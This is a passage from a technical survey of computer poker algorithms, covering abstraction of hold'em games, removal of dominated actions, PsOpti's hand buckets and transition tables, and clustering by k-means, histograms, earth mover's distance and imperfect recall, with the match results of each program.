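52 + 7 × 2,652 + 49 × 132,600 = 6,516,016.

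In each of them, each player has four information sets and ten sequences for the rest of the round. The program has a row for every sequence of one player and every information set of the other, plus two for the start of the game. That makes 14 × 6,516,016 + 2 = 91,224,226 rows, and the same number of columns.

GameShrink reduced this to 1,237,238 rows and columns. Gilpin and Sandholm then removed some dominated strategies, which made the program slightly smaller. An LP solver found the exact solution in 8 days using 25 gigabytes of memory. The original program would have taken the same machine about 120 years, by the rule of thumb that solving time grows at least with the square of a program's size.

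Like human players, the solution bluffs, sometimes plays a strong hand passively to hide its strength, and sometimes checks and then raises when the opponent bets. It also *semi-bluffs*, betting with a hand that is probably behind but may improve, such as the queen of hearts in the earlier example. Kuhn's poker has no semi-bluffs because no cards appear after the betting starts.

### Removing dominated strategies and actions

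A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy does better against everything the opponent might do. It is *weakly dominated* if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Someone who wants only a single equilibrium can safely remove strategies of either kind, as Kuhn did when he assumed that nobody would call with the jack.

However, removing a strategy may not make the game tree smaller, because other strategies may still use all of the removed strategy's moves. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore looks for individual moves to remove. A move at an information set is strictly dominated if the player could replace it with some mixture of the other moves there, leave every other decision unchanged, and do better against every opponent strategy that allows the information set to be reached.

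Comparing only the payoffs at the leaves can miss a dominated action. Suppose that both players have $1,600, the blinds are $100 and $200, and player 1 may only fold or go all-in. Folding a pair of aces in the small blind always loses $100, while going all-in sometimes loses $1,600. But going all-in has a higher average payoff against every possible calling strategy, so folding is dominated.

Ganzfried's test uses the sequence form. Let y be the opponent's realisation weights, let (Ay)(a) be the player's payoff from the sequence that ends with move a, and let r(y) be the probability of reaching the information set if the player makes the moves that lead there. To test a move c, the program looks for probabilities p(a) for the other moves that make the number ε as large as possible in

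sum of p(a) × (Ay)(a) − (Ay)(c) ≥ ε × r(y), for every possible y.

The move is strictly dominated exactly when ε can be positive. There are infinitely many possible values of y, but duality turns the condition into a linear program of polynomial size, much as it did for Koller and Pfeffer's method. A similar program detects weak dominance. The test works only in two-player games with perfect recall, and only for moves after which the player has no further decisions. In Rhode Island hold'em, it would not apply to an opening bet, because the player may have to respond to a raise or act in a later round.

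The all-in-or-fold game meets this condition everywhere, since each player acts at most once. Player 1 goes all-in or folds, and player 2 then calls or folds. Both start with 169 distinct hands. Ganzfried removed dominated moves repeatedly and counted the hands for which both moves survived:

| Stack, in big blinds | Undecided hands, player 1 | Undecided hands, player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84 | 73 |
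| 5 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

With stacks of 5 big blinds, removing dominated moves took four rounds. The first round left going all-in as player 1's only move with 108 hands. It could not rule out going all-in with even the weakest hands, because player 2 might fold everything. Once player 2 could no longer fold good hands, going all-in with a nine and a two of different suits became dominated, and the second round removed it.

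Every equilibrium of the reduced game extends to an equilibrium of the original, and in a two-player zero-sum game the value stays the same. But removing a weakly dominated move can eliminate other equilibria of the original. Even removing a strictly dominated move can eliminate equilibria that depend on an empty threat, meaning a self-damaging move that a player threatens but never has to make. The reduced game also doesn't specify how to play in positions that arise only after a removed move. Ganzfried's proof assigns arbitrary choices there, so the resulting strategy can fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes, as some of Gala's strategies did.

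The two-player games in this experiment are small enough for a linear program to solve without first removing bad moves. Ganzfried expects removal to help more in games with more players. It had already made three-player Kuhn poker solvable in seconds. Checking for domination doesn't find every bad move, because some games contain moves that no equilibrium uses but that no mixture of other moves dominates.

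### Why Texas hold'em remains too large

The same kind of merging works in Texas hold'em, but far too many different hands remain. Fu, Yin and colleagues, in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, give the number of classes left after merging hands that differ only by an exchange of suits:

| Round | Combinations of private and shared cards | Classes after merging | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
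| Preflop | 1,326 | 169 | 7.8 times |
| Flop | 25,989,600 | 1,286,792 | 20.2 times |
| Turn | 1,221,511,200 | 55,190,538 | 22.1 times |
| River | 56,189,515,200 | 2,428,287,420 | 23.1 times |

There are only 24 ways to rename four suits, so merging hands that differ only in the names of their suits can reduce the number of hands by at most a factor of 24. The linear program for limit hold'em would still be about 20 million times as large as the one that took 8 days to solve for Rhode Island hold'em.

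GameShrink reduced the linear program for Rhode Island hold'em 74-fold. This is more than a factor of 24, so it must also have found other equivalences. For example, if the two shared cards have different suits, nobody can make a flush, and suits no longer affect the result. But even a 74-fold reduction would leave limit hold'em with more than 4 trillion information sets.

To shrink the game further, a program has to merge hands that are similar but not equivalent. The isomorphism test can't help choose them, because it only shows whether two hands are equivalent. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Observation Models and Historical Information Integration in Poker Hand Abstraction*, point out that merging by isomorphism cannot measure how different two hands are, so it gives a clustering algorithm no distances to use. A king and a queen of the same suit fail the test just as a king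 and a two do, although a player would usually lose much less by treating the king and queen alike. Gilpin and Sandholm later loosened the test to accept near matches, which gave up the guarantee of an optimal strategy.

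## PsOpti: Texas hold'em reduced to a few buckets of hands

Billings and colleagues applied linear programming to the whole of two-player limit hold'em, which required merging hands that were only roughly alike. Their PsOpti programs of 2003 were the first to approximate optimal play for the full game. The researchers replaced the game tree of about 10^18 nodes with several models of about 10^7 nodes each. Solving each large model with the sequence form and a commercial solver took less than a day and up to two gigabytes of memory. They called the resulting strategies "pseudo-optimal". Each strategy is optimal for its model but is not guaranteed to be accurate, or even reasonable, in the real game.

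Earlier researchers had solved only fragments of hold'em. In 1999 Alex Selby solved a version with no betting after the preflop round, and in 2000 Takusagawa approximated play for three particular flops and betting sequences. The best earlier program for the full game, Poki, relied on expert knowledge, simulations and a model of its opponent. In the two-player game, it lost more than 0.8 small bets per hand to a strong human player, which is more than it would have lost by folding every hand.

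### Fewer bets and fewer rounds

Games with fewer cards are easier to solve, and Billings and colleagues studied their methods on decks of 8 to 24 cards. But these games have a different structure from Texas hold'em, so their solutions are a poor guide to it. For Texas hold'em itself, they kept the full deck and simplified the betting.

They first lowered the limit on bets in each round from four to three. A round can then lead to the next in seven ways instead of nine, so there are 343 betting sequences from the flop to a showdown instead of 729. In their experiments this had little effect on the strategies or on what each player could expect to win. A limit of two bets would have left only 125 sequences, but it changed the optimal strategies radically, so they rejected it.

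Leaving out a whole round saves much more. For preflop play, Billings and colleagues used a model that stops after the betting on the turn. It averages over the 44 possible river cards and gives each player a share of the pot equal to their chance of winning. Suppose the pot holds 10 small bets and one player needs a heart on the river to win. If nine of the 44 cards are hearts, that player gets 9/44 of the pot, or about 2 small bets. In the full game, the player could also bet when a heart comes and fold without losing more when it does not. If the opponent always called that bet, it would be worth another 0.4 small bets on average.

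Errors of this kind mainly affect the turn, the last round in the model. They matter less on the flop and perhaps hardly at all before it, because the model still includes two rounds of betting after the preflop round. A model with only the preflop round, like Selby's, cannot represent plans that span several rounds, such as waiting to raise with a very strong hand.

Billings and colleagues also tried merging the turn and the river into one round with two new cards. They could not tell how large a bet in the merged round should be, and at every size they tried, the solutions differed substantially from those of the three-round models.

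### Solving the play after the flop separately

The other models start at the flop and cover the last three rounds. Both players see all the betting, so positions that follow different preflop betting never share an information set. A program can therefore solve the play after each preflop sequence separately, provided that it knows how likely each player is to hold each hand at the flop. Those probabilities depend on the preflop strategies, and finding them exactly would require solving the whole game. The three versions of PsOpti dealt with this in different ways:

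| Program | Preflop play | Models from the flop on | Assumption about the hands at the flop | Buckets per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti0 | always calls | one, for a pot of two bets | all hands equally likely | 7 |
| PsOpti1 | Selby's solution | four, for pots of two, four, six and eight bets | all hands equally likely | 7 |
| PsOpti2 | solution of a three-round preflop model | seven, one for each preflop betting sequence | probabilities from the preflop model | 6 |

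PsOpti1 accounts for the number of preflop raises only through the size of the pot. It ignores who raised and what can be inferred from the raises about the players' cards. PsOpti2 uses this information. Suppose that, in the preflop model, a player reraises with 80% of the best tenth of hands and 10% of the others. After a reraise, the best tenth make up 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, of the hands the player may hold. PsOpti1 would still use 10%.

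### Sorting hands into buckets

PsOpti also needed *bucketing*, the kind of grouping that Koller and Pfeffer had proposed in 1995, because reducing the number of bets and rounds did not shrink the game enough. Ideally, a player can play all the hands in a bucket the same way without losing much.

The simplest way to sort hands is by their chance of being ahead now. Billings and colleagues improved on this by dealing out all possible future cards and counting how often each hand would beat a random hand. They used this measure to divide the hands into five or six buckets, with fewer hands in the strongest buckets because strong hands lead to more raising and need finer distinctions.

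Another bucket held weak hands with high potential. On a flop of the king of hearts, the eight of spades and the two of hearts, for example, a player with the seven and six of hearts has nothing yet, but nine of the 47 unseen cards would complete a flush on the turn. In a solution with five strength buckets and one high-potential bucket, players bluffed mostly with the high-potential hands, and sometimes played them exactly like the strongest ones. These are semi-bluffs, like those in the solution of Rhode Island hold'em. A model with six strength buckets and no high-potential bucket cannot separate these hands from others of similar strength.

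Billings and colleagues thought it would be better to plot every hand by strength and potential and look for clusters, which later researchers did with algorithms. They kept the simpler scheme because the solver could handle only six or seven buckets per player. Using six buckets on the flop, seven on the turn and eight on the river made no clear difference.

The limit on buckets follows from the size of the linear program. With seven buckets and three bets per round, the number of situations in which a player can begin a round is

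7 + 7 × 49 + 49 × 343 = 17,157.

As in Rhode Island hold'em, each situation adds 14 rows to the program, for a total of about 240,000. This is about a fifth the size of the program that Gilpin and Sandholm later solved for Rhode Island hold'em. Adding the preflop round would multiply the size by about 49, since there are seven preflop buckets and seven ways for the preflop betting to continue. The researchers therefore had to choose between splitting the game and using even coarser buckets.

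### Transition probabilities in place of cards

Once the hands are in buckets, the model contains no cards. When the dealer turns up a shared card in the real game, the model moves the players at random from one pair of buckets to another, according to a table of *transition probabilities*. The table has to cover pairs because the players' hands are not independent, since a card that one player holds is unavailable to the other.

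A small game shows how to fill in such a table. The deck has eight cards, two each of jacks, queens, kings and aces. Each player receives one card, and the dealer then turns up one shared card. Before the shared card is turned up, a jack or queen goes into the "low" bucket and a king or ace into the "high" bucket. Afterwards, a player who has paired the shared card is in the "strong" bucket and anyone else is in the "weak" one.

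Suppose player 1 has a low card and player 2 a high one. Of the six remaining cards, one pairs player 1, one pairs player 2, and four pair nobody. If both players have low cards, there are two cases. One time in three they hold the same rank, and neither can make a pair. Otherwise the chances are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6 as before. The average chance that player 1 makes a pair is therefore 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9, and the same is true of player 2. The full table is:

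| Buckets before (player 1, player 2) | strong, weak | weak, strong | weak, weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | 1/9 | 1/9 | 7/9 |
| low, high | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| high, low | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| high, high | 1/9 | 1/9 | 7/9 |

With seven buckets per player, PsOpti's table for each new card has 49 rows and 49 columns. Billings and colleagues estimated the probabilities after the flop by going through every continuation of a few typical flops. For the flop itself, they used sampling or partial enumeration, because going through every possible flop would have taken much longer.

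The table saves a lot of space, but the players in the model no longer see which shared card was dealt. In the eight-card game, suppose player 1 has a queen and does not pair it, and player 2 has a high card. According to the table, player 2 then has a pair with probability (1/6)/(1/6 + 2/3) = 1/5. In the real game, the probability is 1/3 if the shared card is a king or an ace and zero if it is a jack. Player 1 should play these cases differently, but the model treats them the same.

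In *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, Billings (2006) considered this the major liability of the method. A player with a medium pair should welcome a two on the turn and fear an ace, but the model has only one table for both. In an extreme case, the five shared cards may be an ace, king, queen, jack and ten that no private card can improve, so every showdown is a tie and nobody should fold. The program did make mistakes of this kind, and the researchers added a separate check to block obviously bad decisions. Billings suggested separate tables for different kinds of turn card, but the linear programs were already as large as the researchers could conveniently solve.

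### Playing the solution

During a hand, PsOpti finds the bucket of its real cards, looks up the move probabilities for that bucket and the betting so far, and picks a move at random. Billings and colleagues refined this step with *bucket splitting*. Suppose the solution calls 60% of the time with a bucket and raises 40% of the time. The program can instead call with every hand in the weaker half of the bucket and raise 80% of the time with the stronger half. If the halves are equally likely, the overall frequencies stay the same, but the program raises only with the better hands. The change may make the strategy more exploitable in theory, though Billings argued that an opponent could hardly detect it.

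### Matches between programs

Billings and colleagues played the programs against each other in matches of at least 20,000 hands, and some of more than 100,000. The opponents included Anti-Poki, which they designed to exploit Poki, and Aadapti, a simple program that gradually adapts to patterns in its opponent's play. Each column below gives one program's average winnings in small bets per hand. The standard error was usually below 0.03.

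| Opponent | PsOpti1 | PsOpti2 | PsOpti0 | Aadapti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti2 | +0.090 | | −0.069 | −0.118 |
| Aadapti | +0.251 | +0.118 | +0.163 | |
| Anti-Poki | +0.156 | +0.054 | +0.135 | +0.178 |
| Poki | +0.047 | +0.045 | +0.001 | +0.550 |
| Always calls | +0.546 | +0.505 | +0.418 | +0.905 |
| Always raises | +0.635 | +0.319 | +0.118 | +2.615 |

PsOpti1 won every match, although its lead over Poki was small compared with the margin of error. The last column shows how much less a program wins when it ignores its opponent. Aadapti lost to all three versions of PsOpti, but it won about four times as much as PsOpti1 did from a program that always raises, and nearly 12 times as much from Poki.

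PsOpti0 only broke even with Poki because it never folds bad hands or raises good ones before the flop. PsOpti0 won 0.144 small bets per hand when both programs had to call before the flop, as its model assumes. Billings, an expert player, played more than 2,000 hands against it under these conditions and could not beat it.

### Why PsOpti1 beat PsOpti2

PsOpti2 lost to PsOpti1 by 0.090 small bets per hand, at least three times the usual standard error. Yet it should have been the better approximation, because it used the preflop betting to estimate the players' hands. Billings and colleagues found programming errors in PsOpti2, and its preflop buckets seemed badly chosen. Either problem could have distorted the hand probabilities that the later models used. PsOpti2 also had one fewer bucket per player.

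Later versions with the same design overtook PsOpti1, but by then the researchers had found a flaw in the design itself. A game can have many optimal strategies, but the preflop model produces only one, and an opponent who follows another may reach the flop with quite different hands.

Three-card poker has the same problem. In one optimal strategy, player 1 always bets with the king, and in another, player 1 never bets at the opening. Suppose a program solves the play after a pass assuming that player 1 uses the first strategy. If the program holds the queen, a pass then means that player 1 must have the jack. Betting and passing both win $1, so the program may well bet. But if player 1 is using the second strategy and has the king, the bet loses $2 instead of the $1 lost by passing. The program's combined strategy is therefore exploitable, even though each part is optimal under its own assumptions.

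Neil Burch, a member of the group, used small games to prove that joining two such solutions need not produce an equilibrium. The mismatch between the models was easy to see in hold'em, where the program sometimes reraised before the flop, built a large pot, and then folded to a single small bet. If the pot is seven times the size of the bet, calling is profitable for a player who wins more than one time in eight, and nearly every hand has at least that chance. The preflop model had probably made the opponent's hands look too strong.

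Billings concluded that assuming a particular model of an opponent can be much worse than having no model, and that it is often safer to treat all hands as equally likely. Researchers later developed sound ways to solve part of a game separately.

### Matches against people

More than 100 volunteers played the programs online. Over 46,479 hands, PsOpti1's opponents lost an average of 0.057 small bets per hand. The standard deviation for a single hand is about 6 small bets, which gives a standard error of about 0.028, so PsOpti1 probably had a real advantage over this group. PsOpti2's opponents lost an average of 0.015 small bets per hand over 15,125 hands, which is well within the standard error of about 0.05. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the groups were different and some people may have played PsOpti2 only after practising against PsOpti1.

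Results against PsOpti1 are listed separately for five novices, all of whom lost, by 0.116 to 0.433 small bets per hand. Some volunteers became frustrated when an odd-looking play by the program happened to win, and then played worse. One experienced player, after losing a 1,000-hand match, thought the program had worked out how they played, although PsOpti does not model its opponents.

The strongest opponent was Gautam Rao, the biggest winner in the history of the oldest online poker game. Rao played 7,030 hands against PsOpti1 over several days and won 0.048 small bets per hand, or about 340 in total. The standard deviation was 5.756 small bets for a single hand and therefore about 480 for the whole match, so the result does not show who was better.

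Rao began with a very aggressive style, which puts most human opponents under pressure. PsOpti1 kept calling to the end, sometimes with no more than a queen or a jack as its highest card, and caught many bluffs. At one point Rao lost 300 small bets in fewer than 400 hands, and after 3,700 hands Rao was 200 behind. Rao then stopped to reconsider, returned with a less aggressive style, and won 600 small bets over the next 1,100 hands. Knowing that PsOpti1 did not adapt helped, because Rao could repeat a line of play to test for a weakness without the program exploiting the pattern.

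Billings later reanalysed the match with a method that removes much of the luck. After each hand, it uses both players' cards to compare the value of their actual decisions with that of a standard betting policy. By this measure Rao's advantage was only 0.011 small bets per hand, with a standard error of about 0.025. The change of style was a good decision, but much of the winning streak that followed was luck.

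The analysis also broke down the results by betting round. Rao lost 0.080 small bets per hand before the flop, mainly by folding about 16% of hands and giving up the blind each time. On the flop Rao gained 0.074, possibly because PsOpti1 folded too easily, and the last two rounds added 0.017. Rao's estimated results also improved as the match went on, which suggests that Rao was learning to play against the program.

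### What a patient opponent could learn

The results against volunteers and in a single long match are weak evidence of how exploitable the program is, because few of these players had time to find its weaknesses. Billings and colleagues estimated in 2003 that an expert who understood the design could win at least 0.20 small bets per hand. After long practice, Billings won about 0.3 per hand from PsOpti1 and more than 0.4 from its successors.

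Billings traced these winnings to a few habits of the later versions, which the group called Sparbot. These programs rarely played a strong hand passively, so a check or call usually meant a weak hand, and the opponent could bluff. They also bet too often after the opponent checked, so the opponent could check and then raise as a bluff. Billings thought a few sentences would be enough to teach another expert to beat them.

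Vexbot, a program from the same group, could also find such weaknesses. It builds a model of its opponent during play and searches for the most profitable reply. According to the University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group, Vexbot won gold at the 2003 Computer Olympiad and Sparbot took silver. An early version of Vexbot beat Sparbot by 0.052 small bets per hand and a later one by 0.145. But Vexbot typically needed several thousand hands to find a winning strategy, and in one match it needed about 80,000.

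## Clustering poker hands by algorithm

PsOpti's designers defined its buckets manually, which was practical because the solver could handle only six or seven per player. Later programs used hundreds and then thousands of buckets, too many for an expert to define, so researchers turned to algorithms to group the hands.

### From near matches to k-means

Gilpin and Sandholm began with a lossy version of GameShrink, their program for merging equivalent hands. The user sets a threshold for each round, and the program merges two hands if their difference is within it. Their first Texas hold'em program, GS1, used the resulting buckets and was competitive with Sparbot and Vexbot, but Gilpin and Sandholm found serious faults in the method.

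GameShrink's worst fault is that it chains similar hands together. Suppose seven hands have winning chances of 39, 42, 45, 50, 54, 58 and 80%, and the threshold is 5 percentage points. GameShrink merges the first hand with the second, the second with the third, and so on, until the 39% hand and the 58% hand are in the same bucket. The user also can't choose the number of buckets. To get a linear program of the right size, the user has to guess the thresholds, run GameShrink and try again. A single run on the first three rounds of Texas hold'em took more than a month.

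Gilpin and Sandholm replaced GameShrink with *k-means*, a standard clustering algorithm in which the user chooses the number of buckets, k. The algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each hand to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its hands and repeats both steps until nothing changes. With the same seven hands, k = 3 and starting centres at 39, 42 and 80, it runs as follows:

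| Pass | First bucket | Second bucket | Third bucket | New centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 42, 45, 50, 54, 58 | 80 | 39, 49.8, 80 |
| 2 | 39, 42 | 45, 50, 54, 58 | 80 | 40.5, 51.75, 80 |
| 3 | 39, 42, 45 | 50, 54, 58 | 80 | 42, 54, 80 |

A fourth pass changes nothing. From other starting centres, k-means can settle on a worse grouping, so Gilpin and Sandholm ran it several times.

After the first round, the program also has to decide how many buckets to give each bucket from the previous round. Gilpin and Sandholm could handle 15 buckets before the flop and 225 on the flop, but giving every preflop bucket 15 flop buckets would be wasteful if some preflop buckets contain much more varied hands than others. Suppose one preflop bucket leads to flop hands with a 48, 50 or 52% chance of winning, and another to hands with a 20, 50 or 80% chance. If four flop buckets are available, giving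 two to each preflop bucket leaves a total squared error of 2 + 450 = 452, while giving one to the first and three to the second leaves an error of only 8.

To find the best division, Gilpin and Sandholm ran k-means on each preflop bucket i with every k from 1 to 30 and recorded the expected error c(i, k). They then solved an *integer program*, which is a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers:

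minimise the sum of p(i) × c(i, k) × x(i, k) over all i and k.

Here p(i) is the probability of preflop bucket i, and x(i, k) is 1 if that bucket receives k flop buckets and 0 otherwise. Each preflop bucket must receive exactly one value of k, and the total number of flop buckets may not exceed 225. This type of problem is NP-complete, but a commercial solver solved this instance in less than a second. The same procedure then divided 900 buckets on the turn.

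The linear program for these three rounds took 6 days and 70 gigabytes of memory. To test the clustering separately, Gilpin and Sandholm played the new program, GS2, against a version that still used GameShrink's buckets. GS2 won 35 of 50 series of 1,000 hands, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the two programs were equally good. It won an average of 0.0273 small bets per hand, but this is weaker evidence because the standard error was 0.0268.

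### What an average hides

Like Shi and Littman's ranking, clustering by the average chance of winning can group hands with very different prospects. Suppose one hand on the flop will beat about half of the opponent's possible hands whatever cards come next. Another is a *drawing hand*, which is weak now but may improve. Half the time it will beat 90% of the opponent's hands, and otherwise only 10%. Both hands win about 50% of the time, so k-means puts them in the same bucket. But a player with the drawing hand can bet if the right card comes and fold if it doesn't, while a player with the other hand faces the same doubtful decision in every round.

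One remedy is to average the square of the final strength. This gives 0.5² = 0.25 for the first hand and (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41 for the drawing hand. The University of Alberta's Hyperborean combined both averages in the competitions of 2007 to 2009. However, in *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Burch and colleagues (2013) call the squared measure only a partial solution.

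Even the whole distribution of final strengths doesn't show *when* the player will learn how strong the hand is. Suppose two hands are each equally likely to end up very strong or very weak, but the turn card decides the first and the river card decides the second. Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen point out in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games* that the first hand is better because the player pays less to find out. If the hand fails on the turn, the player can fold without calling any of the larger bets in that round.

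### Histograms of the next round's buckets

To solve this, Gilpin and colleagues described each hand by a histogram of its probabilities of entering each bucket in the next round. Suppose the turn has three buckets: weak, strong and undecided. The hand that the turn card decides has the histogram (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the hand that the river card decides has (0, 0, 1). K-means can compare histograms as it does single numbers, using the ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here the distance is √(1/4 + 1/4 + 1), or about 1.22, so the two hands are far apart.

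Computing these histograms requires the next round's buckets, so the algorithm works backwards from the river. To find the preflop buckets, it first sorts all the river hands into 5 clusters by their chance of winning. It then groups the turn hands into 10 clusters by their histograms over the river clusters, and the flop hands into 20 clusters by their histograms over the turn clusters. Finally, it sorts the 1,326 starting hands into 20 buckets by their histograms over the flop clusters. The preflop histograms therefore also reflect what may happen on the turn and river.

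For the flop, the algorithm repeats the backward pass separately for each preflop bucket. If a bucket contains only pairs of aces, for example, the pass considers only hands with two aces. An integer program again divides the flop buckets, giving each preflop bucket between 18 and 51. The algorithm handles the turn the same way. River hands can no longer change, so the algorithm clusters them only by their chance of winning.

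The resulting program, GS3, had 20, 800, 4,800 and 28,800 buckets in the four rounds. This abstract game was too large for a standard LP solver, so Gilpin and colleagues used an iterative algorithm, Nesterov's excessive gap technique. After 24 days on four processors, neither player could gain more than 0.027 small bets per hand by changing strategy in the abstract game. GS3 was the first such program to treat all four rounds as one game, which avoided the mismatches PsOpti had between separately solved parts.

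GS3 beat Sparbot by 0.033 small bets per hand over 200,000 hands, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.056, and it beat GS2 by 0.222. It also won all 20 of its matches against Vexbot, by an average of 0.142. Each match lasted 100,000 hands, which gave Vexbot plenty of time to learn, but it did no better in the last 10,000 than before. GS3 differed from GS2 in its number of buckets and its treatment of the rounds as well as its clustering, so these results don't show how much the histograms helped.

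*Expectation-Based Versus Potential-Aware Automated Abstraction in Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) compared the two kinds of clustering. Gilpin and Sandholm used Rhode Island hold'em, which they had already solved exactly, so they could test strategies against an optimal opponent as well as against each other and against their worst-case opponents. According to Johanson and colleagues, clustering by average strength gave better strategies with few buckets, while clustering by histograms gave better ones with more. A likely reason is that a program with few buckets must first separate strong hands from weak ones. The histograms are also rough when the next round has only a few buckets.

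### Earth mover's distance

The ordinary distance between histograms ignores how different the buckets are from one another. Suppose that there are five buckets, from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong), and three hands with these probabilities of ending in each:

| Hand | Bucket 1 | Bucket 2 | Bucket 3 | Bucket 4 | Bucket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
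| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Hands A and B are both steady, and B is only slightly stronger, while C will often become very strong. Yet the ordinary distance from A to B is √(1 + 1) = 1.41, and from A to C it is only √(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.85. The distance is smaller when two hands share probability in the same bucket, as A and C do in bucket 2, but it is not reduced by buckets 2 and 3 being neighbours.

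*Earth mover's distance* is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Turning A into B moves all the probability by one bucket, so the distance is 1. Turning A into C moves 0.6 of the probability by three buckets, so the distance is 1.8 and A is closer to B than to C.

The same thing happens with real hands. Johanson and colleagues computed both measures for four starting hands, using histograms of their strength after all five shared cards:

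| Pair of hands | Average strengths | Difference in average | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sixes; king and queen of spades | 0.633; 0.634 | 0.001 | 5.286 |
| Two fours; jack and ten of spades | 0.570; 0.575 | 0.005 | 6.212 |
| Two fours; two sixes | 0.570; 0.633 | 0.063 | 3.101 |
| Jack and ten; king and queen of spades | 0.575; 0.634 | 0.059 | 3.103 |

Clustering by average strength would group the pair of sixes with the king and queen, whereas clustering by earth mover's distance groups the two small pairs together and the two drawing hands together.

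When the buckets lie on a line, a program can compute the distance in one pass by adding up the differences between the running totals. In potential-aware clustering, the next round's buckets do not lie on a line because they differ in more than strength. Finding the least work then requires solving a linear program, and programs that compare millions of hands usually approximate the distance.

### Forgetting earlier buckets

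With perfect recall, a program has to keep track of which bucket its hand was in during every earlier round. If there are ten preflop buckets and each splits into ten in every later round, the river has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 buckets. Many of them may contain similar hands that differ only in how strong they were in earlier rounds. For example, a hand that has been strong since the flop and one that became strong on the river must stay in separate buckets, even if the player should now treat them alike.

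In 2009, Waugh and colleagues proposed *imperfect-recall abstraction* for poker. The player remembers the betting and the current bucket but forgets the earlier buckets. The program can then cluster all the hands of a round together, and the number of buckets in one round no longer limits the number in the next. Johanson and colleagues compared these two abstractions of limit hold'em:

| Round | Points in the betting where a player must act | Buckets with perfect recall | Buckets with imperfect recall |
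|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 8 | 10 | 169 |
| Flop | 70 | 100 | 9,000 |
| Turn | 630 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| River | 5,670 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

Both abstractions have about 57.3 million information sets. Every river bucket appears at 5,670 points in the betting, so removing one frees enough memory for nine turn buckets or 81 flop buckets. The second abstraction has a tenth fewer river buckets than the first, which leaves room for 90 times as many flop buckets, nine times as many turn buckets and a separate bucket for each of the 169 distinct starting hands. With perfect recall, using 169 preflop buckets would leave enough memory to split each bucket into only about four in each later round.

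In return, the program loses the guarantees of perfect recall. The abstract game may have no equilibrium in behaviour strategies, and the sequence form no longer applies. The iterative algorithm CFR still runs, but Johanson and colleagues note that the known convergence proofs do not cover the imperfect-recall abstractions that poker programs typically use.

*Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes the leading practical method of the time, which Ganzfried and Sandholm published in 2014. The method combines potential-aware clustering, using earth mover's distance, with imperfect recall. It no longer needs the integer program because there are no earlier buckets to divide the new ones among.

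### Comparing the methods on Texas hold'em

Earth mover's distance adds nothing on the river, where a hand's final strength is a single number. For that round, Johanson and colleagues divided the 169 starting hands an opponent might hold into eight groups and computed each hand's chance of winning against each group. Before the flop, for example, two sixes and the king and queen of spades have almost the same average strength, but against the group of pairs from eights to aces, the sixes win 18% of the time and the king and queen win 39%. K-means then clusters the hands by the ordinary distance between their lists of eight numbers.

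Johanson and colleagues combined these methods into twelve abstractions of about 57.3 million information sets each, six with perfect recall and six with imperfect recall. They ran CFR on each for four days, played every pair of strategies for 10 million hands, and computed how exploitable each strategy was in the full game. They also ran CFR-BR, a variant in which the opponent uses no abstraction and always plays a best reply. With perfect recall, CFR-BR approaches the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction allows. The table gives results for six of the abstractions, in small bets per hand:

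| Clustering before the river; on the river | Recall | Average match result | Exploitability, CFR | Exploitability, CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average strength; average strength | perfect | −0.008 | 0.289 | 0.090 |
| average strength; average strength | imperfect | +0.001 | 0.358 | 0.095 |
| earth mover's; average strength | perfect | −0.006 | 0.282 | 0.091 |
| earth mover's; average strength | imperfect | +0.015 | 0.340 | 0.081 |
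| earth mover's; eight opponent groups | perfect | −0.005 | 0.283 | 0.084 |
| earth mover's; eight opponent groups | imperfect | +0.021 | 0.282 | 0.065 |

("Average strength" here combines the plain and squared averages before the river.)

Every imperfect-recall strategy beat every perfect-recall strategy. The best strategy combined imperfect recall with earth mover's distance before the river and the eight opponent groups on the river. It won all eleven of its matches, beating its perfect-recall counterpart by 0.025 small bets per hand. The exploitability of the CFR strategies did not reflect this difference, since these two were practically tied. The CFR-BR results agreed better with the matches and had the same top three abstractions.

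The comparison also shows that the methods' benefits depend on one another. With perfect recall, earth mover's distance alone barely changed the exploitability CFR-BR could reach. With imperfect recall, earth mover's distance reduced exploitability from 0.095 to 0.081, and adding the opponent groups reduced it to 0.065. Imperfect recall did not help unless the program also redistributed its buckets. When Johanson and colleagues kept the bucket counts of the perfect-recall version (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000), exploitability was 0.090, slightly worse than the 0.084 with perfect recall.

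They also varied the size of the abstractions. The advantage of earth mover's distance and opponent groups over average strength grew with the number of buckets, which fits Gilpin and Sandholm's result on Rhode Island hold'em. Still, the best of the twelve could lose 0.065, more than the 0.05 that a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

### The limit on methods that discard history

Imperfect recall allows a program to use some of the past, but the usual clustering methods ignore all of it and describe a hand only by its present and future chances. In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, presented in May 2026, Fu and colleagues worked out how much such a method can distinguish at best.

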